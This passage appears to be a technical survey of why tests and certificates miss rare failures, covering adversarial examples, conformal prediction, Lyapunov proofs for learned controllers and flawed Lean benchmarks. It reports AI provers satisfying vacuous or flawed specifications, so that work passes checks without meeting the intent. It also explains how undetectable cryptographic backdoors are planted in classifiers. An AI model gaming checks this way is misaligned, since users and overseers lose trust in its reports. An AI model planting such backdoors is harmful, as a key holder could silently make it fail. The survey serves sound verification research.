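Only 29% of the CIFAR-10 images were within reach of the set, whereas nearly all would be if the images were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere. Concentration therefore can't account for all of the 53% error rate under attack, and it may account for less than 29%, since the search may have missed an even better set. For digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the robust network was close to the estimated limit. These figures don't prove that better classifiers can be trained, because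 finding a suitable set of images is easier than training a network whose errors all fall inside it.

### More pixels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a related theorem that applies even to a classifier with no errors. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 1. Suppose that the classifier gives a class's label to at most half of all possible images and that the density of the class is nowhere above U. The share of the class that is either misclassified or within distance ε of another label is then at least

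1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This form corrects a misprint in the published theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues identified in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or within distance 1 of an input with another label. By comparison, opposite corners of the space are 100 apart with 10,000 pixels. A classifier that may abstain can avoid this result because it doesn't have to label most of the space.

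Real classes are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put a box around each class in three image collections, aligned it with the directions in which the class varies most, and estimated the box's volume. For seed photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, which have n = 27,648 colour values, the volume was about e^(−2.91n) on average. U must then be at least e^(2.91n), and the bound is informative only if the mean squared change per value exceeds 2.91/π, or 0.93. That is almost enough to swap black and white throughout the image. The estimate is rough, because the researchers made 30,000 images per class by altering only 300 photographs. But actual attacks typically needed a mean squared change of only a ten-thousandth to a millionth, or less.

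Although the theorem doesn't apply, attacks got easier with more pixels. The same team trained 192 networks on the three collections, with each image reduced to four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. In the food pictures, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 to about 2.

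The number of dimensions may not itself be the cause. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging images of digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the total distance needed to fool every possible classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. In their experiments, ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted doubling, so the extra weakness came from ordinary training. Tanay and Griffin likewise found that linear classifiers needed about the same change per pixel for digits of 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels.

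In the 2026 experiments, however, larger pictures contained real extra detail, and even networks trained on adversarial examples became easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the images or the design of the networks caused this.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Random noise is concentrated even if images are not. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) adds noise with standard deviation σ to every value of one image and measures the share μ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

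For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is √3072 × 0.1, or about 5.5, away from the original. A 1% error rate on these noisy copies therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical copy is.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but for most of the images that Ford and colleagues tested, the error rate on noisy copies predicted the distance to the nearest error fairly well. The model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which predicts such an error at distance 0.246. The team found one at 0.189. They also found an error with a different label at 0.024, so assuming a flat boundary can overestimate the distance to the nearest error by a factor of ten.

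### Statistical certificates

A *statistical certificate* bounds a failure rate by sampling. If a system passes N tests drawn independently at random from a distribution, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/N. For the network that Gilmer and colleagues tested on 20 million points, the bound is 1.5 in ten million. This bound is valid, but it gives no information about the errors at distance 0.18.

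*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to robustness. It defines *robustness risk* as the probability that a random input has a neighbour within distance r on which the network violates the chosen requirement, such as keeping the same label. The certificate gives an estimate of this risk that is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. If a program could check each input perfectly, about 26,500 random inputs would be enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

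Checking an input perfectly usually takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues count an input as robust even if a share of up to t of its neighbours violate the requirement. When t is tiny, ordinary sampling almost never finds a violation, so they use *multi-level splitting*. The program draws random neighbours and keeps those on which a wrong label comes closest to beating the correct one. It then makes new variations of these and repeats the selection until a wrong label beats the correct one. If it keeps one in ten at each stage and needs nine stages, the estimated share is 10⁻⁹. To save time, the program does this for only some inputs. For the rest, it uses a faster estimate that assumes the correct label's lead is normally distributed, and corrects that estimate using the results from the first group.

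The relaxation matters if an attacker chooses the neighbour. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off one millionth of a ball of radius r can lie within 0.09r of the centre. An input can therefore meet the relaxed criterion with t set at one in a million even though a change of less than a tenth of the permitted size would flip its label. Li and colleagues justify the relaxation by noting that defences that add random noise to the input work when violations are rare enough. For a system without such a defence, the certificate covers only random disturbances.

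The certificate also depends on where the random inputs come from. Li and colleagues draw them from a probabilistic program, a model that experts design and fit to examples so that it generates only meaningful inputs. The bound on sampling error does not account for differences between the program's inputs and those users will submit.

### Averages that hide a group

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns any predictor into one that gives a range. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the simplest form of the method, the doctor fits a predictor to half of the past data and measures its errors on the other half. Suppose the second half has 99 patients and the doctor wants the range to contain the true value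 95% of the time. The doctor then takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 6 units, the range for the next patient is the prediction plus or minus 6.

If the next patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how accurate the predictor is.

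But the 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. If such patients make up 4% of the population and the ranges are right for 99% of other patients, the overall rate is still just above 95%. If the clinic later opens a branch at a university and the share of patients under 25 rises to 40%, the overall rate falls to about 59%, even though the method hasn't changed.

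It would be better to have a 95% guarantee for almost every individual, where "almost" allows exceptions of probability zero. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, which they credit to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014), showing that any method that achieves this for all possible distributions must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero by itself. When the inputs include a continuous measurement such as exact weight, this applies to almost every patient.

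The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out an exception among a small enough group of patients. For any patient description x and any outcome y, however absurd, we can change the distribution so that patients extremely similar to x always have outcome y. If such patients are rare enough, the past data will almost certainly look the same as before, so the method will give the same range. But the guarantee also covers the changed distribution, so the range must include y with probability at least 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem this way, for every y.

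Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall meet it, because even if all the failures, 0.5% of the population, fell in a single group of 10%, they would be only 5% of that group. These ranges can be extremely wide, and the team's main theorem shows that no method that has to protect every possible group can do essentially better.

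Protecting a limited list of groups is feasible. The doctor can measure errors separately for patients under 25, but needs at least 19 of them to get a finite range at 95%. Barber and colleagues give a method for groups of similar patients, with a penalty that depends on how complicated the list of groups is. Any group that nobody thought to list in advance has only the average guarantee.

### Exceptions that no tester can find

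The absurd outcome in that proof is hypothetical, but someone who trains a network can deliberately plant an exception. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a trainer can do this to any classifier in a way that no efficient tester can discover by submitting inputs.

They use *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one for a new message is practically impossible without the secret key. The altered classifier reads part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker controls the output. Otherwise the classifier gives the same output as the original.

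A tester sees a difference only after submitting a valid signature, which amounts to forging one. The proof therefore assumes that forgery is hard, which follows if there are *one-way functions*, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one in 2¹²⁸ random strings is a valid signature, a billion tests per second for the age of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding one. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for images that hides the message and signature in the picture.

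This kind of backdoor is close to what Szegedy and colleagues imagined. If the message and signature fit into tiny changes to the pixels, almost every image has an exceptional input close to it, and random testing never finds these inputs. The measured error rate can be low and accurate, yet the person with the key can still make the model fail.

The theorem applies to testers who can only submit inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that this construction is hidden from someone who can read the weights. A sound verifier with the weights could not certify a region that contains valid signatures. It would probably run out of time, since finding a counterexample would mean forging a signature. Sampling the same region would produce a misleadingly low error rate.

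### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model may answer billions of queries, so a harmful output with a probability of one in a billion can still occur. An evaluation with a few thousand queries will probably miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, even when that probability is far too small to measure by repeated sampling. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of queries.

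They found that the highest probabilities grow in a roughly regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. A hundredfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the probability is 10⁻² for the riskiest of a million queries and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100 million. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

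This improves on counting failures because it can give a warning before any failure has occurred. But it assumes that the test queries are a fair sample of later use and that the pattern among the riskiest ones continues. Suppose one query in a million belongs to an unusual type that produces the harmful output half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, so the forecast would almost certainly be based only on other types. A billion queries would include about 1,000 of the unusual type and produce about 500 harmful outputs. A planted backdoor is an extreme case, since its triggers are absent from any sample of ordinary use.

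Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures, but failures can also happen together, as they did when a power cut affected many robotaxis at once. Users may also share the failures they find. If someone publishes a query that triggers a failure 1% of the time and 100,000 people try it, about 1,000 of them will get a failure, and the query may not have existed when the developer forecast the number of failures.

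## Learned controllers whose unverified region is where they end up

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a robot arm, and its commands influence which state it reads next. A good controller brings the machine to a target state and keeps it there, so most of its inputs are states close to the target. Many recent proofs about learned controllers don't cover those states.

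### A quantity that must keep falling

To prove that a machine reaches its target, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number V computed from the machine's state. V must be zero at the target. Everywhere else, it must be positive and decrease as the machine moves. The target is then *asymptotically stable*, meaning that paths starting close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) discusses the system dx/dt = −x + x³. Its target is x = 0, but it also stays still at 1 and −1. With V = x², the chain rule gives dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. A path that starts at 0.9 can never pass 0.9, because V would have to rise, and it converges to 0.

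The target's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which paths converge to it. One can certify part of this region by choosing a level c and checking that V falls at every state with V ≤ c except the target. If the set of states with V ≤ c lies entirely inside the region the solver has checked, no path that starts in this set can leave it.

Engineers traditionally designed V by hand, often from the physics of the machine, as Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) explain in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. A neural network can now learn V instead. Training penalizes the network at sampled states where V breaks one of the conditions. A solver then searches the whole region for violations, including states between the samples. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves there are none, the network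 is a valid Lyapunov function for that region.

### Why the check fails near the target

At the target, the machine stands still and V is at its minimum, so V stops falling there, and it falls very slowly nearby. In the example, dV/dt is about −0.02 at x = 0.1 but only −0.00000002 at x = 0.0001. A solver that can't distinguish rates smaller than a millionth from zero can't confirm that V is falling within about 0.0007 of the target.

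Greater precision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a solver must prove that x³ ≤ x²/2 for every x from 0 to 0.1. It bounds each side separately, and finds that x³ lies between 0 and 0.001 and x²/2 between 0 and 0.005. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove the inequality, and the solver splits the interval in two. It can then prove the inequality from 0.05 to 0.1, but from 0 to 0.05 the ranges still overlap. However often the solver splits the interval, a piece next to zero remains undecided.

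*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) describes this difficulty for existing solvers and neural-network verifiers. Both sides of the inequality are zero at the target, so states arbitrarily close to it look like possible counterexamples.

### The excluded ball

A common response is to exclude a small ball around the target from verification. Huang, Li and Yin did this in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (January 2026), which studies systems that switch between several modes of operation. They excluded the ball to avoid "pathological numerical issues such as arithmetic underflow", and they call the resulting system "practically stable".

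The clause appeared again in November, in work on controllers that act at fixed time steps. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) "exclude a small neighborhood" of the origin, which is the target, from verification. They say this can give practical guarantees but "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin".

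Ledesma Martin and Pauli's formal result about regions of attraction nevertheless assumes that V falls everywhere except at the target. The solver has not verified this assumption, because its check leaves out the ball around the target. They also put considerable effort into extending the certified region outwards. For an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must balance upright, the certified region for their best type of network had an average area of 132 in the plane of angles and speeds. Checking further rings around the original region raised this to 821, but the ball around the target remained unchecked.

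Anyone can calculate whether a state is inside the unverified ball around the target, but the ball's volume is a very poor guide to how much time the machine will spend there. Suppose a machine starts at distance 1 from its target and is at distance e^(−t) after t seconds. If the state has two coordinates, a ball of radius 0.1 covers 1% of the area of a disc of radius 1. If it has six, as with the position and velocity of a drone, the fraction falls to one millionth of the volume. Yet the machine enters the ball after 2.3 seconds and stays there, so it spends more than 99.7% of a 1,000-second run in the unverified region.

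Making the ball smaller hardly helps. With a radius of 0.0001, the machine enters after 9.2 seconds and still spends 99% of the run inside. It enters without any attacker or unusual event, and a better controller gets it there sooner.

### What the weaker guarantee gives

Outside the ball, V still falls, so paths from the certified region must reach the ball, but their behavior inside it is unknown. Suppose a machine's distance r from the target changes at the rate r(0.0025 − r²) while the machine moves around the target. V = r² falls whenever r is greater than 0.05, so the check succeeds everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1. But the target repels the machine, which ends up circling it at distance 0.05. This may be harmless for a delivery drone but harmful for a surgical robot.

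Huang and colleagues conclude that every path eventually enters the ball and stays there. This needs a further condition, because a path can leave the ball and come back. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the ball has radius 0.1. The highest value of V in the ball is 1, at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). If a path leaves at one of these points, the check guarantees only that V stays below 1 afterwards, so x could come close to 1, which is ten times the ball's radius.

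Once inside the set where V ≤ 1, the path cannot leave it, provided that the whole set lies inside the region where the solver checked V. A certificate with an excluded ball should therefore give the size of this set as well as the size of the ball. If the controller acts in discrete steps, the guarantee also needs a bound on how far a single step from inside the ball can carry the machine.

If the trap is small, the remaining gap may make little practical difference, because sensor noise keeps a real machine from settling exactly on its target anyway. The rounding that most of these proofs ignore can have the same effect. Without a trap, the certificate guarantees very little about the machine's behavior for most of the time it runs.

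### Analysing the ball separately

Several researchers have verified the states near the target with algebra and used a solver for the rest. The method of Liu, Meng and colleagues starts from the linear part of the motion. In dx/dt = −x + x³, the linear part −x contributes −2x² to dV/dt, and the cubic part contributes 2x⁴. If 2x⁴ ≤ x², then V falls at a rate of at least x², so it is enough to prove that inequality. Both sides of it are again zero at x = 0.

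By the mean value theorem, |x³| is at most |x| times the steepest slope of the cubic between 0 and x, which is 3x². So 2x⁴ is at most 6x² times x², and the solver only has to check that 6x² ≤ 1. At the target, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 1, which leaves plenty of room for numerical error. The condition holds for |x| up to about 0.41. A neural Lyapunov function then only has to show that paths from further away reach this inner region.

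For one inverted pendulum, the corresponding check took less than a millisecond and proved convergence from every state. Liu and colleagues also tested the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example. In the harder of two settings, their neural function certified 85% of the true region of attraction, compared with 71% for a sixth-degree polynomial.

In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) close this gap through their choice of V, which is the sum of a squared network output and a quadratic term. They choose the quadratic term so that the leading part of dV/dt is −α times the squared distance from the target. They then bound the remaining terms using the network's weights and the machine's equations, which gives a ball around the target in which V is guaranteed to decrease. In their experiments, the solver skipped a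 ball of radius 0.0001. The proof requires the calculated ball to be at least that large, but they don't report its size for the trained networks.

Liu's work on error bounds uses second derivatives to bound the *residual*, the difference between how fast the network's V falls and how fast it should fall. If a function and its slope are both zero at the target, and its second derivative is at most 2k in size, then the function is at most kx² in size at distance x from the target. Subtracting the network's value and slope at the target makes the residual and its slope zero there. A verifier then bounds the residual's second derivatives within distance 0.1 of the target and checks the original inequality further out. A smaller radius would make the outer check harder, while a larger one would make the inner check harder. For a pendulum, the verified V was within 0.0033% of the exact solution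 everywhere in the region, and the proof took about two minutes.

All three methods have trouble with a system that has no linear part, such as dx/dt = −x³. Starting from x = 1, this system takes 49.5 time units to reach 0.1, while dx/dt = −x takes 2.3. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) handles such cases by building V as the product of a simple function, already proved to work near the target, and a learned factor that equals 1 at the target. The verifier checks V's relative rate of change divided by a suitable power of the distance to the target. With V = x² and dx/dt = −x³, the relative rate is −2x², and dividing by x² gives −2 at every distance, so the checked quantity does not shrink to zero near the target.

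| Method | What it assumes near the target | Formally verified examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value theorem (Liu and colleagues) | A stable linear part | Pendulum, oscillator, power system, systems with 10 and 20 dimensions |
| Matched quadratic term (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos) | A stable linear part and bounded second derivatives | Two systems with two dimensions |
| Second derivatives (Liu) | A stable target and a required rate of fall that is at least quadratic in the distance | Pendulum |
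| Anchored network (Liu) | A stable leading part whose terms all have the same degree | Power system, a two-dimensional system with a cubic leading part |

System size still limits verification. The 20-dimensional example took about 13 hours to verify on a laptop. Liu also tried an anchored network on a ten-dimensional system but could only test it at random states, and describes the result as numerical evidence, not a certificate. About half of roughly a million random states lay in the proposed region, and V fell at every state in that half. Ordinary sampling in ten dimensions would almost never land near the target, so Liu separately tested 262,144 states at distances of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ from it.

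Another approach is to use a ReLU network, which makes V piecewise linear. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies asymptotic stability one piece at a time. It proves that, under its assumptions, it is enough to check that V decreases in the interior of each piece, so the corners between pieces need no separate check.

### One orientation that the controller cannot correct

Some controllers have the opposite kind of exception, a set of starting states that the machine moves away from. One example is a controller that should bring a pointer to angle 0 when the pointer can turn through a full circle. The controller must turn the pointer in opposite directions on either side of the target, so the pointer's velocity has opposite signs there. If the velocity varies continuously with the angle, it must also be zero somewhere on the long way round the circle between those two sides. A pointer that starts there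 never moves.

Suppose a controller turns a pointer toward a target angle, θ = 0, according to the equation dθ/dt = −sin θ. The pointer's speed is zero at the target and at θ = π, directly opposite. From every other angle, the pointer converges to the target. Engineers call a target *almost globally asymptotically stable* if it is asymptotically stable and the starting states that don't lead to it have measure zero.

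Satellites and drones have the same problem in three dimensions. No continuous controller can bring a rigid body to one chosen orientation from every starting state. In *Semi-Global Attitude Controls Bypassing the Topological Obstruction on SO(3)*, Lee, Chang and Eun (2017) explain that the region of attraction must have the same topological shape as ordinary flat space, which the set of all orientations and rotation speeds does not. A common type of controller leaves at least three unwanted orientations where the body can come to rest. The exception set also includes every state from which the body would drift into one of them, for instance by spinning at exactly the right speed.

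Lee (2012), in *Global Exponential Attitude Tracking Controls on SO(3)*, uses a controller with three unwanted orientations, each a half-turn from the right one about one of three perpendicular axes. Lee argues that the exceptions are not a major practical issue if the starting state is random, because the chance of hitting one exactly is zero. But the controller's correcting force weakens near an unwanted orientation, so the body recovers slowly.

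For the pointer, we can calculate the delay. Let δ be its distance from the bad angle, so δ = π − θ and dδ/dt = sin δ. The solution is

tan(δ/2) = e^t · tan(δ₀/2),

where δ₀ is the starting distance. If δ₀ is 10⁻⁶, the pointer needs ln(2 × 10⁶), or about 14.5 time units, to get a quarter-turn away from the bad angle. If it starts at a distance of 1, it needs only 0.6.

Each tenfold reduction in δ₀ adds only 2.3 time units, and a random angle has about a three in ten million chance of lying within 10⁻⁶ of the bad one. With random starts, the exception is therefore much less serious than the excluded ball, which every path reaches in ordinary operation. But starting states are often not random. For example, an operator who commands a half-turn can put a satellite almost exactly at the bad orientation for its new target.

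### Noise at the dividing line

A discontinuous controller can remove the bad angle if measurements are perfect. Suppose the pointer always turns at full speed in the shorter direction, and turns left if the two directions are equally long. Then it never stands still away from the target, even at θ = π, and the controller works from every starting angle.

Measurement errors can bring the problem back. Suppose the pointer moves 0.001 radians between readings, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.01 radians. Near the bad angle, an error can make the pointer appear on the other side of the dividing line, so the controller turns it back towards the line. If this keeps happening, the pointer jitters there forever. Random errors would probably let it escape before long, but an attacker who controls the sensor could hold it there with errors of less than one degree.

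Learned controllers can have such dividing lines too. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) studies controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It calls a state critical if paths on either side of it go in opposite directions, as when a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. In two examples, controllers trained with the standard methods PPO and DQN were not robust to small measurement noise near these states, and the vehicle could get stuck.

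The remedy is to give the controller a memory, so that its command depends on its previous choice as well as the latest reading. Engineers call this *hybrid control*, because the state changes smoothly while the stored choice changes in jumps. For example, the controller could store the direction the pointer is turning and reverse it only if a reading shows the pointer more than 0.1 radians on the wrong side of the dividing line. After a reversal, the pointer is at least 0.09 radians from the line and moving away. An error of 0.01 radians can't make it appear 0.1 radians on the other side, so the controller doesn't reverse it again. The pointer may take a slightly longer route, but it no longer gets stuck.

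*Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation* applies the idea to a robot with one round obstacle in its way. Cheniouni, Berkane and Tayebi (2024) had designed a continuous controller that left the robot standing still if it was directly behind the obstacle, in line with the obstacle's centre and the target. The new controller has three modes and stores the current one. In one mode, the robot drives straight to the target. In the other two, it goes round the obstacle towards one of two artificial targets, placed on either side of the real one. Each artificial target creates its own line of bad positions, but the controller changes mode before the robot gets too close to that line. The robot therefore reaches the real target from every starting position.

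Lee's hybrid controller for orientation switches between several measures of the error. At each unwanted orientation where one measure would let the body rest, another measure is lower. The controller switches only if the difference is large enough, which protects it from noise. However, Lee, Chang and Eun point out that a sudden change in the command can set off vibrations or other motions that the designers did not model.

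Their alternative moves the target temporarily. If the body starts too far from the desired orientation, the controller follows a substitute target close to the body's current orientation, and that target then moves smoothly to the real one. The command changes continuously over time, and the body reaches the desired orientation from every start. The discontinuity that topology requires is now in the choice of the first substitute target, so two almost identical starting states can lead to very different routes.

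## Formal statements and proof checkers searched by AI provers

When two directions are equally short, a controller still has to choose one, so its designer picks an arbitrary rule such as "turn left". The proof checker Lean similarly assigns arbitrary values to undefined expressions. Ordinary mathematics gives 1/0 no value, but Lean sets it to 0. Lean also gives 2 − 3 the value 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the square root of −1 the value 0 in the real numbers.

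These conventions save work. Functions in Lean are normally *total*, meaning they return a value for every input of the right type. If division accepted only nonzero denominators, users would have to prove that b ≠ 0 whenever they wrote a/b. Instead, only the theorems that need this condition include it. For example, (a/b)·b = a needs b ≠ 0, but (a + c)/b = a/b + c/b holds even for b = 0, because both sides are then 0.

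The *kernel*, the small program that checks every step of a Lean proof, can't tell whether a theorem means what its author intended.

### An arbitrary value in place of an exception

The statement "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, where 1/0 = 0, so choosing x = 0 proves it. Conversely, "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 = 0.

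A theorem with the condition x ≠ 0 doesn't cover zero. Assigning a value to 1/0 instead makes the theorem cover zero too, in a way nobody intended. If the theorem is about all inputs, zero is one more case to prove, and if the theorem fails there, the whole statement is false and has no proof. If the theorem is that some input with a given property exists, zero is one more candidate, which can make a hard or false statement trivially true. A complete addition formula for elliptic curves also returns an answer for every input, but its answers are all correct.

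The Collatz conjecture provides a small example of a forgotten exception. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (July 2025), Sweeney asked other Lean users about a supposed proof. Within six minutes, one of them noticed that the statement did not exclude zero. Half of 0 is 0, so a sequence starting at 0 never reaches 1.

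The statement was therefore false, and the file also contained 32 errors, so the missing condition hadn't helped anyone. But a prover asked to *disprove* the statement would have immediately found a valid proof that is irrelevant to the conjecture.

### Flawed statements in benchmarks

Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems translated into Lean. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched 13 versions of five benchmarks for mistakes of this kind. Their programs looked for risky expressions such as a division, tried to prove that the denominator could not be zero, and issued a warning if the proof failed.

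They issued 4,833 warnings for about 10,300 problems, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. This is not an error rate. The same problem can appear in several versions, and a condition may be present in a form that the programs didn't recognize. Only 398 warnings came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, and about half of those appear to concern unsound axioms in a single benchmark. (An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything.)

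One faulty problem was *vacuous*, meaning that nothing could satisfy its hypotheses. It concerned the smallest period of a sequence and required that no smaller number be a period. No sequence met this requirement, presumably because shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

Mistakes in formal statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. An earlier audit of 488 competition problems, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), corrected more than 300 Lean statements but found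 only 16 unprovable problems. Many of the others had left out part of the original problem or made it easier.

The most thoroughly confirmed figures come from verified programming, where an AI writes a program and proves that it meets a specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 such tasks. They judged 80 of its reference specifications to be flawed. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

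Twenty-one of the specifications had misinterpreted the task. Many of the other flaws concern unusual inputs or conditions that are too easy or impossible to meet:

| Flaw | Specifications | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "if … then" | 15 | An invalid input can make the specification impossible to meet |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Lean groups the conditions differently from what the author intended |
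| Claim about impossible inputs | 7 | For example, a list must have length n even when n is negative |
| Truncated arithmetic | 4 | A negative difference becomes 0, or a fraction loses its remainder |
| Default value outside a list | 4 | Reading past the end of a list returns an arbitrary value |
| Missing edge-case clause | 4 | The specification omits a case such as an empty list |
| Trivially satisfied condition | 5 | A program can meet the condition without doing the task |

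Writing "and" instead of "if" in a specification can accidentally include an input that was meant to be excluded. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. The specification "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" excludes the empty list. "The list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" is false for the empty list, so no program can satisfy it for all lists.

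CLEVER also asked the agents to write their own specifications and prove them equivalent to the reference ones. It counted two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfied both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, whatever they require. Anthropic's model Claude proved two such equivalences between unsatisfiable specifications. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each specification, which serves the same purpose as giving a robustness certificate with an input that it covers.

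In the audit, attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, because a program can often satisfy a specification that misstates the task. Claude wrote and verified programs for 34 of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks where the flaw probably made the specification weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64. The 34 proofs were formally correct, so a user who read only the result would have had no warning of the flaw.

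### Translations that claim nothing

AI models now write many Lean statements. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six systems translate 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the translations were faithful. It labeled a translation vacuous if, for example, its conclusion was simply "True".

| System | Exercises with a statement Lean accepted | Faithful translations | Vacuous translations |
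|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95.5% | 51.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 45.1% | 2.2% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 24.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.5% | 25.8% | 2.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 11.9% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 20.2% |

Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, used GPT-5 but retried whenever Lean rejected its answer. Its share of vacuous statements was twice that of GPT-5 alone. Retrying might favour vacuous statements, since they contain little that could fail Lean's checks. But Codex also produced more faithful statements, so the comparison is only weak evidence of such an effect.

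The judge's verdicts are uncertain too. LEAN-GAP treats the scores as a comparison between models and relies on human reviewers for its published dataset. This caution seems justified, because when Ospanov and colleagues examined another model's translations, an automated judge had approved about 97% of them and people only about 66%. Stronger models than those in the table are now available, but Lean can still accept a statement that mistranslates the original.

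### Correct answers to the wrong Erdős problems

Statements written outside Lean can have this problem too. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave its research agent Aletheia 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open on a website. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI verifier selected 212 that might be correct.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 answered a reading he had not meant, often a trivial one.

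Feng and colleagues found that many of the website's problems are flawed if read literally. In some cases the website had left something out, and in Problem 75 the mistake was in a paper by Erdős. Most often, though, Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because it hadn't been given the website's conventions, so not all 50 answers correspond to faulty statements.

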